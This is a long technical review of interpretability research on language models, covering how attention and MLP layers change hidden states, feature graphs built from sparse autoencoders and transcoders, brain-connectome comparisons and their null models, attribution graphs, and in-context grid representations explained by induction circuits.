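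Real weights rarely produce the second case. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, more even attention made tokens more similar in most heads. Súkeník and colleagues also measured the steps separately in Llama 3 8B. Adding each token's own transformed vector, without any mixing, lowered the average cosine similarity. Mixing with the learned attention weights raised it slightly, and mixing with equal weights raised it much more. They scaled each head's output up to the size of the residual stream, so these changes are larger than a single head normally makes.

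Learned attention mixes positions less partly because many heads hardly mix them at all. Some give most of their weight to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a head outputs zero at a position exactly when that position attends only to the sink. Other heads attend mainly to the current token, so they act on each position alone, as an MLP does.

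*Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) reports on networks of about 370 million parameters with seven token-mixing layers in a row, which leaves less to interrupt the mixing. With standard attention and a high learning rate, the tokens in the early layers soon varied along fewer than ten effective directions, and training later became unstable. Networks with Mamba-2, another way of combining tokens, kept many more directions, so the collapse depends on how the layers combine tokens.

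### Where the outputs lie

The evidence so far is about how attention changes token similarity. Other researchers recorded each sublayer's output and compared attention with MLP layers directly.

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran passages from old books through GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. They recorded vectors at six points in each block, including the outputs of both sublayers before and after addition to the residual stream. In two-dimensional plots, attention outputs and MLP outputs from the intermediate layers occupied clearly different regions. (They name GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but number its blocks from 0 to 11, as in GPT-2 small.)

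The separation may have little to do with concepts. Ning and colleagues didn't subtract the average before applying PCA, so two regions would appear even if attention and MLP layers differed only in their average outputs. Such a difference wouldn't affect the distances between outputs of the same layer. Subtracting each layer's average output and plotting the remainder would show whether the two kinds of output also differ in how they vary between tokens.

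Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, measured how the outputs relate to what is already in the stream. They studied 15 models that process both images and text, and gave every update two scores. The first, which I will call novelty for short, adds the change in effective rank to the share of the new hidden states that lies outside the space the old ones spanned. Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors uses:

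effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th direction's share of the total size. The second score, mixing, is the change in how evenly each token's similarity is spread over the other tokens.

| Update | Novelty | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| MLP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Random noise in place of attention's output | 0.61 | −0.80 |
| Attention with random weights | 0.44 | −0.50 |

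Xi and colleagues conclude that attention rearranges information within the existing space, while MLPs expand that space. Attention's novelty score was no higher than 0.062, the score that positional encoding produces by itself. Random weights gave a much higher score, so attention learns to stay within the existing space.

The mixing scores are more doubtful. The printed definition makes the score a difference between two entropies. If all cosines between tokens are positive, as they usually are in language models, the entropy can't be more than about 0.06 below its maximum. A change of 0.61 would require many tokens to point in nearly opposite directions. The published values may be on a different scale, so their order is more informative than their size.

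"Expanding" also overstates what the novelty score measures. The score counts any change in effective rank, including a decrease, and it counts new directions even when the tokens become less spread out overall. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have an effective rank of 2. If an MLP adds (0, 0, 5) to both, it introduces a new direction, but the effective rank falls to about 1.45.

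Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found the opposite pattern in text models. Eliasof gave 14 models questions with several possible answers and measured the effective rank of the tokens in each prompt. The effective rank fell to a minimum in the middle of the network and then rose. Around that minimum, attention raised the effective rank and MLPs lowered it.

The two results can both be right, since an MLP that lowers effective rank can still have a high novelty score. The methods also differ in that Eliasof subtracts the average token before measuring and gives large directions more weight, while Xi and colleagues do neither. Neither study supports a general rule that attention compresses and MLPs expand, or the reverse.

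Xi and colleagues also tested how much the exact attention weights matter by replacing the scores for image tokens with random noise in layers 1 to 27 of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy rose from 65.75% to 66.54% on a test of real-world images and stayed at about 51.8% on a university-level exam. Much of the measured rearrangement of image tokens in these models may therefore be unnecessary for answering the questions.

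### Context moves each word differently

A word's hidden state depends on the words before it. Attention must introduce this dependence, because an MLP alone would treat the same word identically in every sentence. Adding the same vector to every word's hidden state would leave the distances between them unchanged, so a word's neighbours can change only if words move differently from one another.

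Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured these movements in 23 models from six families. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to aspects such as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They then subtracted each word's hidden state in the neutral prompt from its hidden state in each of the other five.

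Words differed in how far they moved and in which direction. In the four models with detailed figures, words with many close relatives in meaning moved less (rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). Concrete words, such as names of objects, deviated less from the average direction than abstract words did (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations leave most of the variation unexplained.

Hu and colleagues find that individual words typically move in directions 38° to 50° away from the average, which suggests a substantial shared movement. If the movements were unrelated, the typical angle would be about 90°. They stress that no single direction dominates, because the leading principal component explains only 7% to 15% of the variance. But principal components normally describe variation around the average, so this percentage doesn't measure the size of the average movement.

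The differences between words are partly shared across models. Hu and colleagues used the similarities between movements in one model to predict the movements of held-out words in another, and did significantly better than chance. They measured at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth, so the movements combine the effects of many attention and MLP layers.

### Layers that correct the previous layer

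Sublayer outputs can also undo one another, as in the partly opposite vectors that Patrawala and colleagues found in neighbouring layers of five of the seven model families they studied. ("Layer" here means a whole block, so its contribution is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs.)

For two contributions of equal length, the average cosine of about −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Only 4% of the second vector's squared length goes into this removal, so most of the vector is orthogonal to the first. The opposition is still too strong to be a coincidence, since contributions from different tokens have cosines close to 0.

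The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the network and occurs almost entirely between adjacent layers. Contributions from layers further apart are mostly perpendicular or point in similar directions. This rules out the explanation that every layer slightly shrinks the whole residual stream, because each layer would then oppose all the earlier ones, not just the one before it.

Training produces the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and stronger and more widespread later.

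MLP outputs oppose both the next layer's MLP outputs and the preceding attention layer's outputs. Attention outputs from different layers tend to point in similar directions. MLPs therefore appear to make the corrections, but attention may supply the information that determines what to correct.

Differences between tokens provide some evidence for attention's role. Patrawala and colleagues counted the corrections at each token, using their cutoff of −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, were among the tokens with the most corrections. Each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text added about one correction per token.

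The special token that marks the start of a text had no corrections. Patrawala and colleagues point out that it has no context to process. But first tokens often carry massive activations, which later layers barely change, and this could also explain the result.

The best evidence that one layer responds to another comes from the scaling experiment. Patrawala and colleagues multiplied a layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2, and the opposition grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote a vector in the missing direction, partly making up for the loss. They caution that extreme settings put the model in states it doesn't normally reach, and that the compensation may be a separate mechanism.

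They also examined which parts of a contribution the next layer removes. A small change Δ in a layer's input changes its output by approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix called the Jacobian. If JΔ = −Δ, the layer cancels the change completely. If JΔ = 0.5Δ, the layer strengthens the change by half.

Patrawala and colleagues looked at the factors for the fifty directions in which the earlier layer's contribution was largest. These factors clustered around −1 and 0.5 in pairs of layers with a correction, and around 0 in pairs without one. The next layer therefore seems to cancel some directions and reinforce others instead of weakening them all equally.

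This result is limited because the fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, and because the factors come from a symmetrised version of J, which leaves out some of what the layer writes. For example, a layer could turn a change of (1, 0) into an output of (−1, 5). The factor for the direction of the original change would be −1, but the layer would have replaced that change with one five times as large in another direction.

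Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers "propose" features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. For example, at the final "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones after attention has gathered the earlier digits. They did not test this explanation.

### Building a word from its pieces

A study of split words gives the clearest example of attention and MLP layers doing different parts of one task. Models often receive a word as several tokens and have to combine them. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that are normally one token in Llama 2 7B and split each into two, such as "poor" into "po" and "or".

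The measure of success was the cosine similarity between the last piece's hidden state at layer 30 of 32 and the unsplit word's hidden state at the same layer. A cosine near 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word. The model's top prediction for the next token was the same for the split and unsplit versions 78% of the time for the fifth of words with the highest cosines, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

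Busigin and Pinter then formed thousands of pairs in which the model rebuilt one word well and the other badly. In one set, the two words shared their last token, as in "po-or" and "err-or", and in the other they shared their first, as in "fo-lder" and "fo-od". For each pair, they copied one sublayer's output from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the final state moved towards the successful word.

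| Output copied at layer 1 | Same last token | Same first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% of the gap closed | 1% |
| MLP | less than 28% | 53% |

Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 1 is the second block. The full gap is from a cosine of about 0.43 to 0.95, so closing 53% of it raises the cosine to about 0.71.

When the last token is the same, only attention can carry information about the first token to the last position, so copying the attention output transfers the missing information. Copying closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but, on a similar measure, only 6.2% for ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat". Most of the effect came from three attention heads.

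When the first token is the same, attention brings in almost the same vector in both runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Copying that vector from one run to the other can't change much, so the 1% result follows largely from the experiment's design and doesn't mean attention is unimportant. The last token differs between the runs, and copying the MLP output transfers the result of processing that token.

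Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits a signal and the MLP combines it with the local token. However, the 53% for the MLP may overstate the combining, because the MLP's output also includes what it computes from "lder" alone. Copying the MLP output from a run in which "lder" follows an unrelated token would show how much of the effect depends on "fo".

Other results support a role for the MLP. Removing its output at layer 1 lowered the score of successful words from 0.95 to 0.78, a larger drop than removing any other MLP's output caused. Scaling the output up from zero raised the score smoothly, which counts against the idea that the MLP simply looks up a stored word once it recognises the pieces.

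The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested. It spanned one to five layers in models that encode the relative positions of tokens by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Longer words also took more layers, with the middle pieces passing information along. The method can't cover rare words and names that have no single-token version, though combining pieces may matter most for these.

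### What a residual-stream graph would have shown

Some of these findings would be visible in a graph of the residual stream, while others need the sublayer outputs or an intervention:

| Finding | Visible in the residual stream alone? |
|---|---|
| Training keeps tokens from merging | Yes, in a threshold graph, because the share of pairs above 0.9 is its edge density |
| Context moves words differently | Yes, by comparing graphs of the same words in different contexts |
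| Attention finds the grid position and the MLP specialises it | Partly, with measurements between the two sublayers |
| Attention and MLP outputs occupy different regions | No, because the stream contains only their sum |
| MLPs add new directions | Not reliably, because distances between items may stay the same |
| Attention transmits a signal and the MLP builds the word | Partly |
| Layers correct the previous layer | No |

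For split words, a graph could show the regrouping. Before layer 1, the states at "or" in "po-or" and "err-or" should be close together. If the graph also includes the unsplit words, each state should later move towards its own word. But measuring before and after each sublayer would probably make the MLP look responsible for nearly all the change, because the three main attention heads write vectors with an average cosine of only 0.053 to the target word's embedding, which would hardly change a state's neighbours in the graph. Only the copying experiment shows how much the result depends on this small signal.

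Layer correction is harder to detect because it may not show up even in a graph of the layers' outputs. Suppose one layer writes the vector aᵢ for each item i, and the next writes exactly −aᵢ. Reversing every vector leaves all distances and cosines between items unchanged, so the two layers have identical similarity graphs, a neighbourhood overlap of 1 and a CKA of 1. They would look redundant even though their outputs cancel. Detecting the cancellation requires comparing the two vectors written for the same item, as Patrawala and colleagues did.

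## What changes when the nodes are learned features or neurons?

So far the nodes have mostly been pieces of text, such as words, tokens or prompts, each with a new vector at every layer. A node can also be part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can then study how concepts relate without first choosing words to represent each one. But they have to decide which parts of the model count as units, and the graph can change with that choice.

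### Directions as nodes

The neurons of an MLP layer are the obvious units, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, which means that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for cleaner units. It rebuilds each hidden state x from a long list of learned directions, called features:

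x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activation (0 or more) and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so only a few dozen of perhaps 16,000 features are active at any token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

A transcoder applies the same idea to an MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input, so each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what the feature responds to, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the predicted output.

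Some of these learned features are essentially single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for features whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, these made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features but 57.9% of all activations. The other features depended more on the training run. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a transcoder trained from a different random seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Retraining the transcoder could therefore change many of a graph's nodes even though the language model stayed the same.

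Learned features capture details that neurons don't. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

### Three kinds of edge

An edge between two features can mean that they have similar directions, that they are active on the same inputs, or that changing one changes the other. A small example shows how far apart these meanings are. Suppose a layer has three features with these directions and activations:

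| Feature | Direction | Activation at four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | (1, 0) | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Oven temperatures | (0, 1) | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Restaurant reviews | (0.8, 0.6) | 0, 0, 1, 2 |

The recipe and oven features are always active together, so their activations have a correlation of 1, but their directions are orthogonal. The recipe and restaurant features have a cosine similarity of 0.8 but are never active at the same token, and their correlation is −0.82. A graph based on direction would connect the recipe feature to the restaurant feature, while one based on co-activation would connect it to the oven feature.

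A researcher can test for a causal effect by subtracting the recipe feature's contribution from the hidden state. At the first token, this changes (2, 2) to (0, 2). If the oven feature depends only on the second coordinate, its activation stays at 2, so there is no causal edge between the two features despite their perfect correlation. But the activation of a feature in the next layer that sums both coordinates would fall from 4 to 2.

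Some researchers estimate possible influence from the weights alone. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the cosine between the direction an earlier feature writes and the direction a later feature reads, then averages these cosines over all pairs between two groups of features. This gives a directed edge, but the edge can be strong even if the features it connects are never active in the same text.

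### Mathematics, code and the length of words

Direction and co-activation can give different similarities between features, but in practice the two are related. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied about 16,000 autoencoder features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features was active within the same 256-token block. They grouped the features by co-activation, without using their directions.

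With two groups, one was most active on mathematics and code and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The mathematics and code group appeared with all five co-activation measures tested. Because the blocks of text are long, these groups may reflect types of document more than individual concepts.

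Li, Michaud and colleagues tested whether features in the same co-activation group also have similar directions. They grouped the features separately by cosine similarity and compared the two groupings. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the labels of the cosine groups. They also used a linear classifier to predict a feature's co-activation group from its direction, and it did 74 standard deviations better than with random directions.

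These results rule out chance, but with thousands of features, even modest agreement can fall far outside the range of shuffled scores. Features with similar encoder directions also tend to respond to similar hidden states, whatever the model has learned. Training an autoencoder on the activations of a model with random weights would show how much agreement arises this way.

The same study searched for analogies between pairs of words. For example, if one direction turns a country into its capital, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. The search among autoencoder features found mostly noise, so Li, Michaud and colleagues examined the hidden states of words at layer 0. Word length was the largest source of variation between the steps at that layer.

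Word length can hide an analogy. Suppose one coordinate records whether a word names a capital city and another records its number of letters. If going from a country to its capital adds 3 to the first coordinate, the step from Austria to Vienna is (3, −1) and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (3, −7). The cosine similarity of these steps is only 0.66, but it would be 1 without the length coordinate.

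To remove such distractions, they used linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions along which known relationships differ most, relative to the variation within each one. The parallelograms became much clearer. Some improvement is inevitable because the method uses the relationship labels, so new word pairs would make a better test. The experiment also used hidden states, so it doesn't show that the autoencoder features contain the same hidden analogies.

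### Following a feature from layer to layer

A word is the same node at every layer, but each layer's autoencoder has its own features, so researchers have to match features across layers before they can say that a concept persists.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, did this by cosine similarity in Gemma 2 2B. They took each feature in the residual stream after a block and found the most similar feature in the stream before the block, in the MLP output and in the attention output. The matches suggest where the feature came from:

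| Match in the earlier stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Close | None | Carried over unchanged |
| Close | Close | Carried over and modified |
| None | Close | Newly written by the MLP or attention layer |
| None | None | Unexplained |

The search always returns the most similar feature, even when nothing is close, so "None" in the table means that the best match has a low cosine similarity. Among 16,384 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would have a cosine of about 0.08. Real features share some dominant directions, which raises this baseline. The method also uses only positive cosines, so it doesn't detect when an MLP layer weakens a feature by writing its reverse.

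Laptev and colleagues then ran text through the model and checked which matched features were active at the same token. Up to about layer 5, the origins were unsettled, and many features had no active match. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP alone and more came from the earlier stream alone, which suggests that late layers write fewer new features. Attention was rarely the source, but this could be because of how they trained the attention autoencoders.

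*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) matched features in GPT-2 small by co-activation over 10 million tokens. A feature for "panic" continued through the first six layers, with correlations of at least 0.96 between neighbouring layers. Other features combined two earlier ones. For example, a feature for Estonia was active almost only when features for the Baltic region and for certain place names had both been active in the previous layer.

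Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to about 80% in the later layers. The apparent conflict with the Gemma result, where late layers mostly carry features over, may come from the different matching rules. Laptev and colleagues accepted the best match as a source if it was active at that token, however low the cosine similarity, so they could count a feature as carried over that Balcells and colleagues would count as new.

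A feature can also disappear from the graph while the model still represents it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's hidden state that the layer's autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They suggest that features may split or merge. In that case, the next autoencoder may describe the same information with different directions.

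Balcells and colleagues got unpromising early results with cosine similarity and preferred co-activation, while Laptev and colleagues found cosine similarity a good guide to which features are active together. Co-activation needs much more data because most features are rarely active. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between two neighbouring layers were active together ten times or fewer.

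Both groups also tested their edges by removing features. When Laptev and colleagues removed a feature's best match from the hidden state, the later feature switched off much more often than when they removed one of its five best matches at random. Features with several active sources were less affected by losing one. Balcells and colleagues found that removing an earlier feature had a larger average effect on features more strongly correlated with it, but they consider correlation only a weak indicator of causal effect.

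A model's output doesn't always depend on its co-active features. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) uses co-activation to find groups of features that control particular concepts. When the paper extended this method to transcoders, removing nearly all of the most active features sometimes left the model's output unchanged, possibly because the transcoder's reconstruction error contained the relevant information.

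### Does a language model have a connectome?

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin (2026) built a co-activation graph for each MLP layer of Gemma 3 270M and 1B, using 1 million tokens of educational web text. They call these graphs a connectome, the term for a map of the connections in a brain. The nodes in each graph are 16,384 features from the layer's transcoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released in *Gemma Scope 2*.

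Deng and Jin report that both models share four properties with the brain's cortex, at similar values. The graphs are small-world, divide into communities, and contain hubs with very many edges, and their structural connections differ from their patterns of joint activity. Deng and Jin conclude that predicting text pushes models towards a network organisation quantitatively similar to that of the cortex.

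The abstract names no null model, and much depends on the choice. Small-worldness, for instance, is usually a comparison with a random graph:

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

C measures how often two neighbours of a node are also joined to each other, and L is the average number of steps between nodes. The other two values come from random graphs. A graph with σ well above 1 counts as small-world. *A Path Already Walked* points out that the random graph has to match the real one in density. For a graph of correlations, matching the density isn't enough.

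If features A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C can't be below 0.62. If the graph links every pair with a correlation above 0.6, the three must form a triangle. Weaker correlations don't guarantee this but still make triangles more likely. *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (2012) shows that correlation graphs can therefore look small-world even when the underlying connections are random. It conjectures that the same happens with other measures that are partly transitive in this way, and with data other than time series.

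Short paths can also arise without any special organisation. *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (2019) finds that in graphs of correlated random data, path lengths grow even more slowly with the number of nodes than in ordinary random graphs. *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (2018) recommends null models that satisfy the constraints on correlations, and notes that many biological and non-biological networks share the brain's small-world structure and communities. If so, finding these properties in a language model doesn't show that it resembles a cortex more than it resembles many other networks.

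Hubs may also have a simple explanation, which is that some features are active more often than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, on average, neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features. Frequent features have more chances to be active alongside others, so they will become hubs unless the edge measure corrects for frequency. Two unrelated rare features, each active at one token in a thousand, will coincide about once in a million tokens, so an edge between them may depend on a single event.

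A mismatch between structure and activity is also weak evidence of a likeness to the cortex, since two noisy or unrelated measures would differ too. Deng and Jin's graphs may still have real organisation. But the four values would support the comparison with the cortex only if they differed from those of simulated features with the same frequencies and broad correlations, and from those of an untrained model.

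In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow methods from brain research but call the analogy "methodological only". Their nodes are attention heads. They measure structural connections from the weights, and functional connections from correlations between the lengths of the heads' outputs. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, which can greatly inflate these correlations. Li, Han and colleagues therefore first remove what the stream's length can predict.

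They tested the method on a known structure in Llama 3.1 8B, where heads work in groups of four that share some weights. Functional connections averaged 0.360 in size within these groups and 0.176 between groups in the same layer. An algorithm that wasn't given the groups put, on average, 79.5% of a group's heads in the same community. Randomly shuffling heads within each layer still gives 68.5%, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Li, Han and colleagues also use null models that rewire the graph while keeping each node's degree, or that preserve each head's own pattern of activity but remove its coordination with other heads.

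### Graphs of neurons

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use hidden-state coordinates, which they call neurons, instead of learned features as the nodes. They build a separate graph for each text and weight each edge by the correlation between its two coordinates over the text's tokens.

A small neural network can estimate from these graphs how well the model predicts a text. For GPT-2, a network given the graph explained 91% of the variation in perplexity on new texts, compared with 39% for one given activations. Results were similar for Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Networks given only the strongest 1% of edges still explained over 60%. The comparison between graphs and activations isn't quite even, because a graph of GPT-2's 768 coordinates contains almost 300,000 different correlations, while an activation vector has 768 numbers.

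Zheng and colleagues also found that nearly 40 of the 50 coordinates with the highest degree were hubs in every text. To test whether models depend on hubs, they set 1% of the coordinates in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the coordinates with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%, and zeroing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest.

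The hubs are important, but the experiment removes nodes, not edges, so it can't show that the model depends on the hubs' connections. A hub might matter because its coordinate has a large constant value that later layers rely on. Replacing each hub with its average value would be more informative, because it would remove the hub's correlations with other coordinates but keep its constant part. The random and high-activation coordinates are useful controls for the intervention, but they aren't null models for the graph. Zheng and colleagues say they haven't yet tested for small-worldness or modularity.

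The correlation graph also depends on which coordinates are used as nodes, since a rotation of the residual stream that doesn't affect the model's behaviour would completely change the graph. The coordinates that stand out in real models may be a product of training, but the graph alone can't show that they are natural units for concepts.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph has a narrower purpose, which is to estimate how features contributed to one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such graphs with transcoders whose features can write to all later MLP layers. The nodes are the features active on the prompt, the token embeddings, the transcoder's errors and the scores of possible next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

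A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the weight is 1.5, it adds 3 to the target's input. On a prompt where the feature is inactive, the edge is 0. A negative weight gives an edge that suppresses the target. These edges have a direction and a sign, and the edges entering a feature add up to its input before any threshold. Cosines and correlations don't add up this way.

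One of their prompts gives the name of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a separate path to features that promote their first letter, and those features lead to others that promote "DAG". A co-activation graph might also connect these features, but it wouldn't show which ones raised the answer's score.

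Full graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Weights alone are often harder to interpret because they include interference between features. This interference could also affect graphs whose edges come only from weights, such as NeuroCogMap's.

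The edges describe a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace the MLP layers. On its own, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. For each attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues add the replacement's errors back so that its output matches the original's exactly, but the two models could still compute that output differently. They therefore change features in the original model and measure the effects on later features, which mostly match the graph.

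Attribution graphs also hold the attention pattern fixed at its values for the prompt. A graph can therefore show what information attention moved from "Digital" to the final position, but not why attention selected "Digital". It explains much more about the MLP layers than about how attention selects its sources.

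## Does the model use the structure that the graph shows?

A similarity graph can't show whether a model uses the structure it shows, so researchers need separate experiments to test this. They have run the most thorough ones on a small grid of words that emerges in a model's hidden states as the model processes a prompt.

### A grid that forms during the prompt

Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They repeatedly moved from one word to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour and listed the words they reached. They gave Llama 3.1 8B this list without describing the grid. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.19, and the model reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

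At several points in the list, Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent 50 tokens. As the list grew, the averages of neighbouring words moved closer together, until a PCA plot at layer 26 looked like the grid. The Dirichlet energy of the averages, which is low when grid neighbours have similar vectors, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. They concluded that the reorganisation "allows the model to perform well" on the task.

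The order of events fits this conclusion, but it would also fit a third process that first produced the grid and later the accuracy. Park and colleagues considered one simpler explanation, which is that the model copies a word's neighbours from earlier in the list. They calculated how quickly accuracy would rise if the model could do this as soon as it had seen a word once. For l randomly chosen words from a set of 16, the expected accuracy would be

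1 − (15/16)^l

This reaches 96% after 50 words. On the two larger graphs used for the comparison, Llama improved much more slowly, and requiring two sightings instead of one didn't make the curves match.

The comparison rules out a perfect copier but not one that needs many repetitions to become reliable. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which repeats the task with other models, treats its copying curves only as a guide to when copying becomes possible. Park and colleagues also found that the steep rise in accuracy comes later for larger grids. A copier that needs many repetitions would show the same delay, because a walk of 1,400 words includes each possible move about 29 times on a 4 × 4 grid but only about four times on a 10 × 10 grid.

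### Recalling which word came next

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model doesn't need the grid. Arditi's alternative is the induction circuit, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The circuit combines two kinds of attention head. A **previous-token head** attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that token to the current hidden state. An **induction head** attends to the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current token.

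Suppose the list contains "apple bird" and later returns to "apple". At "bird", a previous-token head has stored the information that the preceding word was "apple". The induction head attends to this information and raises the probability of "bird". Consecutive words in the list are always grid neighbours, so any word the circuit retrieves is a valid answer.

To find these heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Arditi gave the model sequences of 32 random tokens repeated twice, and ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern. Arditi then set the outputs of the top heads to zero while the model read walks on the grid.

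| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Gone |

Without the top 32 induction heads, the model still has the grid but loses most of its accuracy, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. The last row is harder to interpret because induction heads look up information that previous-token heads write. Removing the previous-token heads would therefore lower accuracy whether or not the model used the grid.

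Ablating the top previous-token heads stopped accuracy from improving as the list grew, but accuracy kept rising when the 32 strongest induction heads were ablated. In the second case the model was still learning from the list, perhaps through weaker induction heads or a different mechanism.

### How mixing neighbours draws a map

Arditi also explains where the grid comes from. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so previous-token heads add part of a neighbour's representation to every hidden state at "apple". The average over many occurrences then contains a little of each neighbour's representation.

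A long ring of words shows the effect exactly. Each word starts with a vector eᵢ of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 0 and the vectors contain no trace of the ring. Each word then adds the average of its two neighbours' vectors:

hᵢ = eᵢ + ½eᵢ₋₁ + ½eᵢ₊₁

The squared length of each new vector is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Adjacent words share two of the original vectors, each with a weight of 1 in one word and ½ in the other, so their dot product is ½ + ½ = 1. Words two steps apart share only the vector of the word between them, so their dot product is ½ × ½ = ¼.

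| Steps apart on the ring | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1.58 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |

A graph that joins each word to its two nearest neighbours is now exactly the ring, although each word received information only from the words beside it.

PCA goes further and draws the whole ring as a circle, even though words three steps apart are as dissimilar as words on opposite sides. To see why, consider a pattern of values that completes m waves around a ring of n words. Mixing multiplies this pattern by

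1 + cos(2πm/n)

With 16 words, it multiplies a single wave by about 1.92 and removes the pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 from word to word. Slow waves therefore grow relative to fast ones. The two single-wave patterns, a sine and a cosine, become the first two principal components, and together they place the words on a circle. Their share of the variance rises from 13% to 37%, so most of the variance is still in other components.

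Arditi did the same with the 4 × 4 grid, using random vectors of 4,096 numbers. After just one round of mixing, a PCA plot showed a clear grid. The real hidden states also showed signs of mixing. When "math" followed "plane", for example, the state at "math" tended to lie between the average states for the two words.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, also found that putting the same words in different places on the grid made the map appear in an almost unrelated plane of the hidden-state space. Mixing would produce this result, because it builds the map from the vectors of whichever words are neighbours.

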